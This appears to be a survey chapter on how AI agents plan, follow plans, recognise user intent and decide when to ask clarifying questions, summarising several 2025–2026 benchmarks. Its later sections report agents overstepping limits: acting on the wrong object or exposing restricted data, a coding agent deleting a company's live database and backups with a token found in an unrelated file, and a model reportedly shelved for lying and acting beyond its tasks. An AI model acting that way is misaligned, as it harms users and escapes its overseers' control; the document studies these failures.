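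The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, was fairly reliable, but only when it had a reference solution. On 720 answers that the researchers had marked themselves, it agreed with them 92.2% of the time with the reference and 80.8% without it. It scored most models higher than the researchers did, by up to 8.3 percentage points, and GPT-5 slightly lower. It overrated its own answers by 3.3 points, less than it overrated several other models. These errors are small enough for the scores to separate GPT-5 from GPT-4o, but too large to rank GPT-5 against Gemini 3 Pro.

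The newest of the 12 models date from 2025 and are several releases behind the leading models of late 2026. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which situations cause trouble than of how often current planners fail.

### Irrelevant tools, broken tools and impossible requests

The irrelevant tools came from the same field as the task but couldn't help with it. For a flight booking, one might check access to airport lounges and another might download an airline's logo. Sun and colleagues added two to ten at a time. GPT-5's score fell from 77.3% to 55.4% on whole plans, but only from 85.3% to 78.7% on next steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 points on whole plans and less than one on next steps. According to the researchers, whole plans suffer more because the model has to choose tools many times without feedback, and one bad choice can spoil the steps that depend on it.

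The scoring rule exaggerates the damage because the judge had to count any use of an irrelevant tool as an error, even if the plan would still have worked. A trip plan with a needless check on lounges would fail, for example. But GPT-5 used such tools only 115 times in 750 whole plans. Even if each use had spoiled a separate, otherwise correct plan, the rule would account for only about 15 of the 22 points. The extra tools seem to have made the rest of GPT-5's planning worse as well. An assistant can reduce the risk by showing its planner only the few tools the task needs.

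In the broken-tool cases, a call has just returned an error, and the catalogue contains a substitute under a different name. The best models switched to the substitute about 77% of the time. GPT-4o did so in only 42.3% of cases, but in another 46.3% it found some other workable tool, which the judge also accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases. Retrying was a mistake here because the error message made clear that the tool was broken, though a second attempt often works with a real airline's server. Almost no model gave up. The second formula describes this kind of recovery, which an agent can manage only if the harness lets it choose a new step after a failure.

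The planners showed larger weaknesses on the impossible requests. These came in four kinds, with 100 cases of each, and the right response was to decline or, where information was missing, to ask for it. GPT-5 responded correctly to 80% of requests with contradictory constraints, 75% of those whose necessary tools were missing, and 89% of those that referred to an absent image. But it responded correctly to only 40% of those that depended on information it couldn't get, such as the name of a hotel the user had mentioned on the phone. Asked to book that hotel, these planners would often have picked one themselves and carried on. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on this kind of request, at 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19%, and only 16% when the tools were missing.

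These refusal rates may understate how often an assistant would refuse impossible requests. The benchmark's standard prompt for whole-task planning includes an instruction to assume that the request is solvable, which would discourage refusals if the impossible cases used it too. Developers can leave that instruction out of their own assistant's prompt.

### Does writing a plan first help the agent finish?

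Sun and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which agents carried out their plans. They tested three models on 200 tasks from each of two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. Each model attempted the tasks without a plan, then with a plan it had written beforehand, and finally with a version of that plan it had revised after criticism.

Writing a plan first improved five of the six results, mostly by a small amount. On τ²-bench, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.54 to 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.57 to 0.62. Qwen3-VL improved the most, from 0.47 to 0.58, but did slightly worse with a plan on ToolSandbox. The revised plans beat the first drafts in all six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.07 on τ²-bench. However, the critic could see the correct solution, though it was told not to reveal it. An assistant booking a trip has no critic that already knows the solution.

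A model can also criticise its own work, though in one study this worked better for whole plans than for single steps. Sun and colleagues gave six open models the list of six error types and asked them to review their plans. All six models' scores improved, one of them from 22% to 51%. The same exercise made five of the six worse at predicting next steps, because they changed answers that were already right.

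A complete plan also lets a planner compare total costs. In another test, Sun and colleagues gave each tool a price and added cheaper combined tools and some overpriced ones. On these 106 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro got 91.2% of its plans right at an average cost of 12.5 units, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82.5% right at 15.4. Both models had already solved all of these tasks without prices, so the test doesn't show how well they would handle cost on harder problems.

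### Do agents follow the plans they declare?

A plan can only help if the agent uses it. In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with four planning modes:

- Predefined: the agent writes a complete plan and never changes it.
- Sequential: the agent carries out one step at a time and may revise the remaining steps after each result.
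- Hierarchical: an upper planner divides the task into subgoals for workers.
- Search: the agent writes several competing plans and runs each from a fresh copy of the environment, and a judge picks the best outcome.

The researchers compared three set-ups. The first was an ordinary ReAct loop with no plan. In the second, Plan+ReAct, the model chose a mode and wrote a plan, and the same loop then received the plan in its context. In the third, Planning-as-Routing, the model chose a mode and a fixed rule passed the task to a separate program for that mode, which made the agent work in that way.

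They ran three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based game, SWE-bench Verified has real software bugs to fix, and WebArena and Mind2Web have tasks on websites.

Oota and colleagues wrote a program to measure whether a Plan+ReAct agent had kept to its plan. It removes any part of the plan that isn't an action, then looks for the remaining steps in the record of what the agent did. A plan counts as followed only if every step appears in the planned order, though other actions can come in between. If the plan is to take a mug from the counter, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine, an agent that checks two counters before finding the mug has still followed it. The program doesn't check whether the actions worked.

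By this measure, agents followed 12% to 45% of their plans on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model, and 42% to 68% on WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none with eight or more.

Part of this decline comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. DeepSeek scored 37% on plans of four or five steps. If its chance of following each step had stayed the same, it would have scored about 24% on plans of six or seven steps, close to its actual 21%. The same calculation gives 36% for Gemma, but it scored only 5%, so Gemma was less likely to follow each step when plans were longer.

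The percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld records agreed on 71 of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. Evidently, it is often debatable whether an agent has followed its plan.

An assistant can also succeed without finishing its plan. When DeepSeek used the hierarchical program on ALFWorld, it succeeded in 84% of tasks but completed every part of its plan in only 37%. In at least 47% of tasks, it reached the goal with some of the plan unfinished.

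### What enforcing the plan adds

Oota and colleagues also made every model use every mode on every task. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where 1 would mean that it solved every task:

| Set-up | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no plan | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Plan+ReAct | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Predefined, enforced | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
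| Sequential, enforced | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Hierarchical, enforced | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Search, enforced | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Mode chosen by the model, enforced | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

Adding a plan to the context made little difference, as in Sun and colleagues' simulated environments. But the best enforced mode scored 0.92 on ALFWorld, against 0.48 for Plan+ReAct, and 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified, against 0.36. Its advantage over the ordinary loop was generally greatest on long tasks.

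The predefined and sequential rows most directly compare a fixed whole-task plan with one that the agent revises at each step. Sequential planning did better in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and predefined planning in five. Sequential planning won with all three models on ALFWorld, where the agent has to find objects whose location it doesn't know. Predefined planning won with two of the three models on SWE-bench Verified. But one of the two more elaborate modes, search or hierarchical, beat both in 11 of the 12 combinations.

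Those two modes also use more computation, so the gains can't all come from making agents keep to their plans. Search ran about three candidate plans per task, so Oota and colleagues ran the ordinary loop three times on each task and had the same judge choose among the results. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's success rate from 0.44 to 0.53, compared with 0.92 for search. Counting a task as solved if any of the three runs succeeded still gave only 0.60, so repeated attempts explain little of search's gain on ALFWorld.

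The smaller gain on SWE-bench Verified, from 0.36 to 0.44, is less certain. Three ordinary runs and a judge reached 0.41, which is more than half of that gain. The best mode on that benchmark was hierarchical, which makes more calls to the model than an ordinary loop, and no control run gave the ordinary loop the same number of calls. But computation isn't the whole explanation, because on ALFWorld search solved more tasks than hierarchical planning while using fewer tokens, with both DeepSeek and Qwen.

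Forcing the agent to follow a plan is also not enough on its own. The predefined mode comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because its program only makes the agent carry out a fixed list of steps. Compared with Plan+ReAct, it raised DeepSeek's success rate from 0.48 to 0.56 on ALFWorld but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.37 on WebArena. The large gains seem to require both a useful structure, such as several different plans or a division into subgoals, and a program that makes the agent use it.

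This form of search also depends on resetting the environment between plans, which an assistant can't do once it has bought a ticket.

### Choosing the mode

The models were poor at choosing a mode. DeepSeek scored 0.72 on ALFWorld when it chose its own mode, but would have scored 0.92 by using search on every task. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, letting the model choose gave worse results than using the best single mode.

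Oota and colleagues then checked whether the models were matching modes to tasks. They kept the number of times a model had chosen each mode but assigned those choices to tasks at random. For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, the random assignment would have scored 0.745 on average, slightly more than the model's actual 0.721. The models' own choices did not reliably beat random assignment in any of the ten combinations tested. The models preferred some modes overall but showed no sign of choosing them to suit the task.

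When DeepSeek chose its own mode on ALFWorld, its success rate fell from 0.72 to 0.66 with extended thinking switched on. Showing it eight example tasks, with the mode that had worked for each, raised the rate to 0.81, the largest improvement in the study. On the other benchmarks, examples raised success by at most 0.05.

Choosing a mode for each task may help less than these failures suggest. A perfect chooser, which picks a successful mode whenever there is one, would have scored 0.95 on ALFWorld with DeepSeek, but that score counts a success in any of four attempts, each in a different mode. Counting a success in any of three search runs gave 0.98. Developers may gain more from finding the best default mode for a kind of work than from having the model choose each time. They have to test for that default with the particular model, since the best mode on ALFWorld was search for DeepSeek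 and Qwen but hierarchical for Gemma.

Reading the plans would not have shown which mode was best either. A language model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and its search plans 2.53, although search succeeded far more often. Within each mode, the grades were almost unrelated to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. A plan that looks sensible may still fail, which weakens one of the main arguments for writing it out in advance.

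### Training models to plan

Developers can also train a model specifically to write plans, but examples are scarce because records of agents at work contain many actions and few written plans. In the training data for *Plan-and-Act* (2025), a system that separates a planner from an executor, one successful run provided about eight examples for the executor and one for the planner.

*Plan-and-Act* makes up the shortfall with synthetic plans. A language model first read records of successful runs and inferred a plan that would have led to each one. GPT-4o then used these plans as examples to generate 10,000 new pairs of requests and plans. The researchers also identified where the planner was failing and generated another 5,000 plans from the training examples most relevant to those failures.

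Generated plans can look right and still be useless, so the later *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) tests them before training. Two agents, one strong and one weak, attempt each task with and without the plan. If the plan makes either agent do worse, the researchers discard it. Selecting plans by their effect on the result is sounder than selecting them by appearance, because the grades on ALFWorld were only weakly related to success.

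Oota and colleagues quote success rates for *Plan-and-Act* of 0.46 and 0.48 on WebArena, depending on the underlying model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using an ordinary loop and no special training in planning, scored 0.46 on the 204 WebArena tasks they selected. The task sets differ, so the comparison is loose, but newer general-purpose models may already have caught up with the specialised planner. *Plan-and-Act* also needs tasks whose success a program or a model can check, which is easier to arrange for a simulated website than for a trip in which the user's colleagues have to agree to new meeting times.

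## How well do planners recognise what the user wants?

Planners usually recognise what the user wants when the request is complete. When something is missing, they often guess and carry on, and they seldom ask about unstated restrictions. For two benchmarks published in 2026, researchers removed information from requests to see what agents would do.

### From fixed intents to open-ended goals

Before assistants ran on large language models, they could usually recognise only the requests their developers had anticipated. The developers wrote a list of intents, such as BookFlight, MoveEvent and CheckWeather, and gave each one a set of slots for the details it needed. When a message arrived, a classifier estimated how likely each intent was and picked the likeliest. Slot filling then extracted the details from the user's words. For "Fly me to Lisbon on Thursday for under €600", the result might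 be:

```
intent:       BookFlight
destination:  Lisbon
date:         Thursday
max_price:    600
origin:       (empty)
```

An ordinary program can detect that the required slot "origin" is empty and reliably ask where the user is flying from, using a question that a developer wrote in advance. But in the full Lisbon request, the user also asks the assistant to move anything that clashes. That is a second intent, and a classifier that picks one intent per message would miss it.

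New services were also a problem, because a system trained on a fixed set of subjects, intents and slots typically needed new labelled examples before it could work with another airline. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) calls this an "ontology bottleneck". To get round it, Google introduced Schema-Guided Dialogue in 2019, with a dataset of more than 20,000 conversations. The model received written descriptions of each service's intents and slots along with the conversation, so it could use a service that was not in its training data.

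MCP has much the same structure. In Schlapbach's comparison, an intent corresponds to a tool, and its required slots to the tool's required arguments. The planner has changed more than the format has. A language model can infer a goal that no developer wrote down, such as being in a particular office in Lisbon at 15:00 on Thursday, and combine several tools to reach it, instead of having to match the request to one entry on a list.

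This flexibility removes a safeguard. A tool's schema lists what the tool needs to run, which may leave out much of what the user cares about. A booking tool requires a flight number and a passenger's name, but has no required field for "don't move the board call". A planner can therefore fill in every argument correctly and still do something the user didn't want.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) treats understanding the goal as the first step of planning, before the agent divides the goal into parts and plans each one. It distinguishes requests that are incomplete or ambiguous from clear requests that the agent misreads, for example because it gives too much weight to the latest part of a long text. A better model may misread less, but it still lacks any information the user left out. Misreading seems to be the smaller problem for strong models.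 In the Agent Planning Benchmark, GPT-5 misunderstood the goal in only 0.3% of its whole plans.

### What a request can leave out

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, divide the information in a request into the goal, the context and the constraints. Any of them can be ambiguous, so that several readings are reasonable, or missing altogether. Applied to the Lisbon trip, the distinction looks like this:

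| Part | What it covers | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the user wants, and what counts as finished | "Sort out Thursday's client meeting in Lisbon", which could mean booking travel, suggesting flights or preparing documents | "Thursday's client meeting is in Lisbon, and I have €600" |
| Context | The people, files, sources and practical details needed to get there | "Get me to the client meeting", when the calendar contains two | No departure airport |
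| Constraints | What the assistant may do, what it may look at, and what it must leave alone | "Move other things if you have to, within reason" | The user wants the board call left alone but doesn't say so |

The original request has gaps of all three kinds, since it leaves open the return flight, the departure airport and what the €600 covers.

An assistant can often find missing context itself, for instance by looking up the user's home airport in past bookings, but it can't look up a goal or constraint that exists only in the user's head. A missing constraint is harder to notice than a missing goal, because the planner has nothing to aim for without a goal but can still make a plan without the constraint. For example, if the user hasn't said that a board call must stay where it is, the calendar tool will let the assistant move it like any other event.

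### Seven versions of the same task

Huang and colleagues published their benchmark, AM-Bench, in October 2026. Its 48 tasks are adapted from two earlier benchmarks and include scheduling a meeting, preparing a sales report and setting permissions on a directory. Each task has a full version and six variants, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the variants and the researchers reviewed them.

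In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal begins, "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal contains the file's name and some restrictions but no request.

The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), with three attempts at every version of every task. That makes 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs, each with a limit of 300 seconds.

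Programs then checked each run for completion and compliance. A run was complete if it produced the required result through the required steps, and compliant if its recorded actions stayed within the constraints of the full version. A run had to be both to count as a success.

| Information | Completion | Compliance | Success | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
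| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

The 13.8% completion rate with the goal missing doesn't by itself show poor planning, because a person given only a file name would also have to ask what to do with it. Agents asked for information or permission in 31.8% of these runs, but the researchers never replied, so most of those runs stayed unfinished. In a closer look at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent neither finished the task nor broke a constraint in 112 of 141 runs. It asked a question in 55 of those. In the other 57 it didn't ask, so the user would not have learned what it needed.

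An ambiguous goal is a better test of recognition, though the scoring is harsh. An agent told to pick a suitable summary of a file might reasonably submit a paragraph about it, but only the number of lines counted as complete. Over three attempts with an ambiguous goal, the same model and harness succeeded at least once in 39.7% of cases, but all three times in only 10.8%. With full information, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. Much of the success with ambiguous goals was therefore luck, and a user who sends the same vague request twice may get different results.

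When the context was ambiguous, agents mainly searched more, and they used 69% more tokens than with full information. GLM-5.3 in Codex called tools for irrelevant sources in 75.3% of these runs, compared with 1.2% when the request named the right source. In the Lisbon example, the assistant would read through old itineraries and several calendars to work out which client the user meant. Success still fell to 27.8%, so the extra searching often didn't help.

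Some of the failures in the table would matter little to a user, because a run also had to follow the prescribed steps to count as complete. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the content checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had skipped a call that lists the available tools and had opened a preview dashboard.

### Constraints that nobody mentioned

With the constraints missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full information, but succeeded in none. The programs were checking for constraints that the agents had never received, so the zero success rate doesn't show that the agents disregarded the user's wishes.

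The meeting-scheduling task shows how this happened. In the full version, the request includes a ban on opening protected profiles, and one tool's description includes a warning that it opens "private readiness metadata" that the task doesn't need. The version with missing constraints leaves out both. The tool's description says only that it opens the readiness profile for the task, and the request includes the words "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that acts on those words breaks the hidden rule against opening protected profiles. Similarly, a user might tell an assistant to "move anything that clashes" and then complain that it moved the board call.

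Agents given full information had a compliance rate of 98.7%, so the zero doesn't show that they ignore rules they know about. It also isn't a fair measure of how well they infer unstated limits, because in cases like this one the wording encouraged the forbidden action. A better test would leave out the prohibition but describe the tools honestly, so that a careful agent had some reason to hesitate.

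The result does show that these agents treated an available tool as one they were allowed to use. Huang and colleagues checked this for GLM-5.3 in Codex on 33 tasks that included the restricted tools in every version. The agent exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full information, 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and 98 of 99 with missing constraints.

The result also shows that completion rates can mislead. A developer who measured only completion would have concluded that removing the constraints did no harm.

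The version with ambiguous constraints is somewhat fairer to the agents. In the scheduling task, the request still forbids them to retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present the restricted profile as part of submitting the result. Agents broke a constraint in more than half of the completed runs with ambiguous constraints. They had to decide whether a general rule covered a specific tool, just as an assistant told to move other events "within reason" has to decide which moves that allows.

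### Good with clear requests, weaker with vague ones

A model's success rate on complete requests poorly predicted its success rate on incomplete ones. With full information, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash all had average success rates between 82% and 84%. Over the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 24.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 17.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna 13.6%. GLM-5.3 succeeded in only about 69% of runs with full information, but came second on the incomplete versions with 23.7%.

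The harness mattered too, and its effect depended on the model. Moving DeepSeek V4 Pro from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised its average success on incomplete requests by 8.6 percentage points, while the same move lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the worst average of the four harnesses, but NanoBot with GLM-5.3 was the best single combination. A developer who changes the model or the harness has to test the pair again, including on incomplete requests.

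### What if someone had answered the agents' questions?

Since nobody answered the agents, Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run that included a question, they replaced the result with the average of the three runs in which the same model and harness had attempted the same task with full information. All other runs kept their original results. If C is 1 for a run with a question and 0 for a run without one, J is the run's actual success and F is the average with full information, then

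estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

and the average over all runs gives the estimates below.

| Information | Runs with a question | Actual success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
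| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing. In that case, 31.8% of runs included a question, and the replacement raised success in those runs by about 75 percentage points, for an overall gain of about 24 points (0.318 × 75). When the constraints were missing, the gain in runs with a question was nearly as large, about 65 points, but only 4.9% of runs included one.

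The estimate for missing constraints is therefore low because agents rarely asked, not because an answer would help little. If every run had included a question, the same formula would have given 76.5%, the success rate with full information.

The method gives a generous estimate for the runs it covers, because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known this from the start. It also ignores anything the agent did before asking. If an assistant moves the board call and then asks whether that was all right, the estimate assumes the call never moved.

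How often an agent asked for clarification depended heavily on its harness, the software around the model. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of these runs in NullClaw but in only 3.0% in OpenClaw. A model that rarely asks may therefore seem confident about what the user wants partly because of its harness.

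### Acting on the wrong thing

An agent may know what kind of action the user wants but apply it to the wrong object or go further than the user intended. A request to cancel "the old booking" is risky if there are three old bookings. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures such mistakes with UnderSpecBench, published in July. Its 69 families of tasks involve running software systems, such as deleting old files, restarting services and silencing alerts. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

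They varied the wording of each request along three axes:

- Intent clarity, in four levels, is how plainly the request states the action.
- Target certainty, also in four levels, is how precisely it identifies the object, from a full unique name to something like "the old one".
- Blast radius, in two levels, is how much damage a mistake could do. A request might concern a contained test system or one that other people share.

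This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total. Only the wording changed between versions, while each task's files, tools and correct action stayed the same. A program compared the system's state before and after each run and counted a boundary violation if the agent had changed the wrong object or exceeded the necessary scope.

Ji and colleagues found that agents violated a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Dividing by the proportion of runs in which the agent acted gives the violation rate they report, 55.8% to 67.8%. This supports the description in their introduction, where the rate is a share of the runs in which the agent acted, over the one in their abstract, where it is a share of all runs.

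| Harness and model | Safe success, all runs | Violation, all runs | Agent acted | Violation, when it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 83.0% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 48.4% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
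| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 48.1% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek V4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only finished tasks.

More questions didn't always mean fewer violations. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it violated a boundary in about the same share of all runs. In Codex, it also had fewer safe successes and less often stopped after only analysing the task or describing what it would do. An agent needs a way to tell when a question is worth the interruption.

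The next table pools all five combinations and shows what happened when agents acted. Each cell compares the clearest requests on that axis with the vaguest, except for blast radius, where it compares the contained system with the shared one.

| Axis | Safe success | Wrong object | Excessive scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target certainty | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent clarity | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
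| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Unclear targets caused by far the most harm. When only one object fitted the description, an agent could often recover from vague wording about the action, but when several did, it tended to pick a plausible one and proceed. As in AM-Bench, the agent could not always have known the right answer, and only one object counted as correct. But stopping to ask did not count as a violation, so the agent always had a safe option.

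The blast-radius results are more worrying, because agents acted almost as often when a mistake could have spread to other people's work (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). A person who was unsure which booking to cancel would probably take more care if the whole team were travelling on it.

Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask about some gaps and not others because only some raise an obvious question. When the target is unclear, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. A large blast radius makes the action more dangerous, but it doesn't mean that any particular fact is missing. This would also explain why the agents in AM-Bench asked much more often about a missing goal than about a missing constraint.

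These figures are for agents working without supervision. The researchers switched off confirmations, so the agents could run commands without a person's approval, which many products require before risky steps. The tasks were also simplified versions of real operations, without the colleagues and records that might have made the target clear.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, well behind the leading ones of late 2026, but newer models can also exceed their instructions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, reportedly in part because it tried to act beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

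### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent made this kind of mistake on a real system. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had erased the company's database and backups in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental businesses lost access to customer records and reservations.

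It had been working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to solve it by deleting a block of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The storage turned out to hold data for the live service. Railway later restored the data.

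When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the live system used the same storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. That explanation fits the events, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

Ji and colleagues cite the incident as an example of an underspecified instruction, because the request did not restrict the agent to staging. The incident does match their benchmark in one respect, since the agent acted on a live system that it thought was a test system. But a more precise request might not have prevented the deletion. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and it broke explicit safety rules that Crane said he had configured.

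Railway's system then let the mistaken deletion go through. Crane complained that Railway's tokens worked across all environments and that its API deleted data without requiring confirmation. A token limited to staging would have blocked the command, even though the agent had misjudged what it was deleting.

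## When should an assistant ask instead of guessing?

An assistant should ask when the answer would, on average, save the user more trouble than the question causes. To judge this, it has to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. In tests published in 2026, agents failed to ask many important questions, and some asked many unimportant ones.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

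Suppose the assistant assumes the user will fly to Lisbon from Berlin, and there is a 20% chance that this is wrong. A ticket from the wrong city would waste €200, so booking without asking loses 0.2 × €200 = €40 on average. If answering a question takes €2 worth of the user's attention, the assistant should ask, unless past bookings already show the departure city.

Now suppose the assistant is only drafting a calendar entry. Its guess still has a 20% chance of being wrong, but a mistake costs €1 to undo. Guessing therefore costs €0.20 on average, so a €2 question would cost ten times as much as it saves.

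If the user's answer would resolve the uncertainty, asking is worthwhile when the probability of a wrong guess is greater than the cost of the question divided by the loss from a wrong guess. For the ticket, that threshold is 2 ÷ 200, or 1%. For the draft, asking isn't worthwhile at any probability.

Decision theorists call the expected saving the value of information, an idea that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961 and Ronald Howard developed in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let p(g) be the probability the planner gives to each reading g of the request, and U(w, g) the value of workflow w if that reading is right. The best the planner can do without asking is

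V(p) = max over w of Σ p(g) × U(w, g)

A question q has several possible answers y, and each would change the probabilities from p to some new p_y. The value of the question is the average improvement:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(p_y) − V(p)

The planner asks the question with the highest value of information (VoI) if its VoI exceeds its cost, then repeats the calculation. In the ticket example, V(p) is −€40 and V(p_y) is €0 whatever the user replies, so the question's VoI is €40.

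Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these probabilities by simulating each answer and then reassessing what the user wanted. One test was predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, given five earlier choices. Others involved guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty for asking.

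It did less well when the penalty for each question was high. In a game that mixed animals with diagnoses, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the best alternative at the three lowest penalties and lost to it at the two highest. At the highest penalty it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0, so asking questions lowered its score more than the answers raised it.

### Acting first when corrections are cheap

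Sometimes the assistant can act, show the user the result and wait for a correction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in a method called REVOIR. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates what happens if the assistant asks first and what happens if it acts and the user may correct it. The assistant asks only if asking first has the higher net value.

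If an assistant guesses wrong in a calendar draft, the user can correct it in a few words, and the correction supplies the same information as an answer to a question would have. But correcting the assistant after it has bought a non-refundable ticket doesn't recover the money.

When users could correct answers to ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method tested with Llama-3.1-8B that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. In a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to cook to a user's preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an agent that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

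### Informative questions that don't change the plan

Another approach is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty the most. Information theory measures uncertainty about the user's goal G by its entropy, H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g), in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has none. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in entropy once the user answers:

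IG(q) = H(G) − Σ P(y | q) × H(G | y)

The formula doesn't account for how the planner will use the answer. A question can therefore be informative without changing the plan, as in the first row of this table.

| Question | Chances of the two answers | Information gain | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the meeting to renew a contract or to agree a new one? | 50% and 50% | 1.00 bit | €0, since the trip is the same |
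| Are you leaving from Berlin? | 80% and 20% | 0.72 bits | €40, from a €200 mistake |
| Is the meeting still in person? | 98% and 2% | 0.14 bits | €11.60, from a wasted €580 trip |

An assistant that chose questions by information gain would start with the only one that isn't worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that used information gain instead of value. When the assistant's first answer was final, this version was about as accurate as the original but asked considerably more questions.

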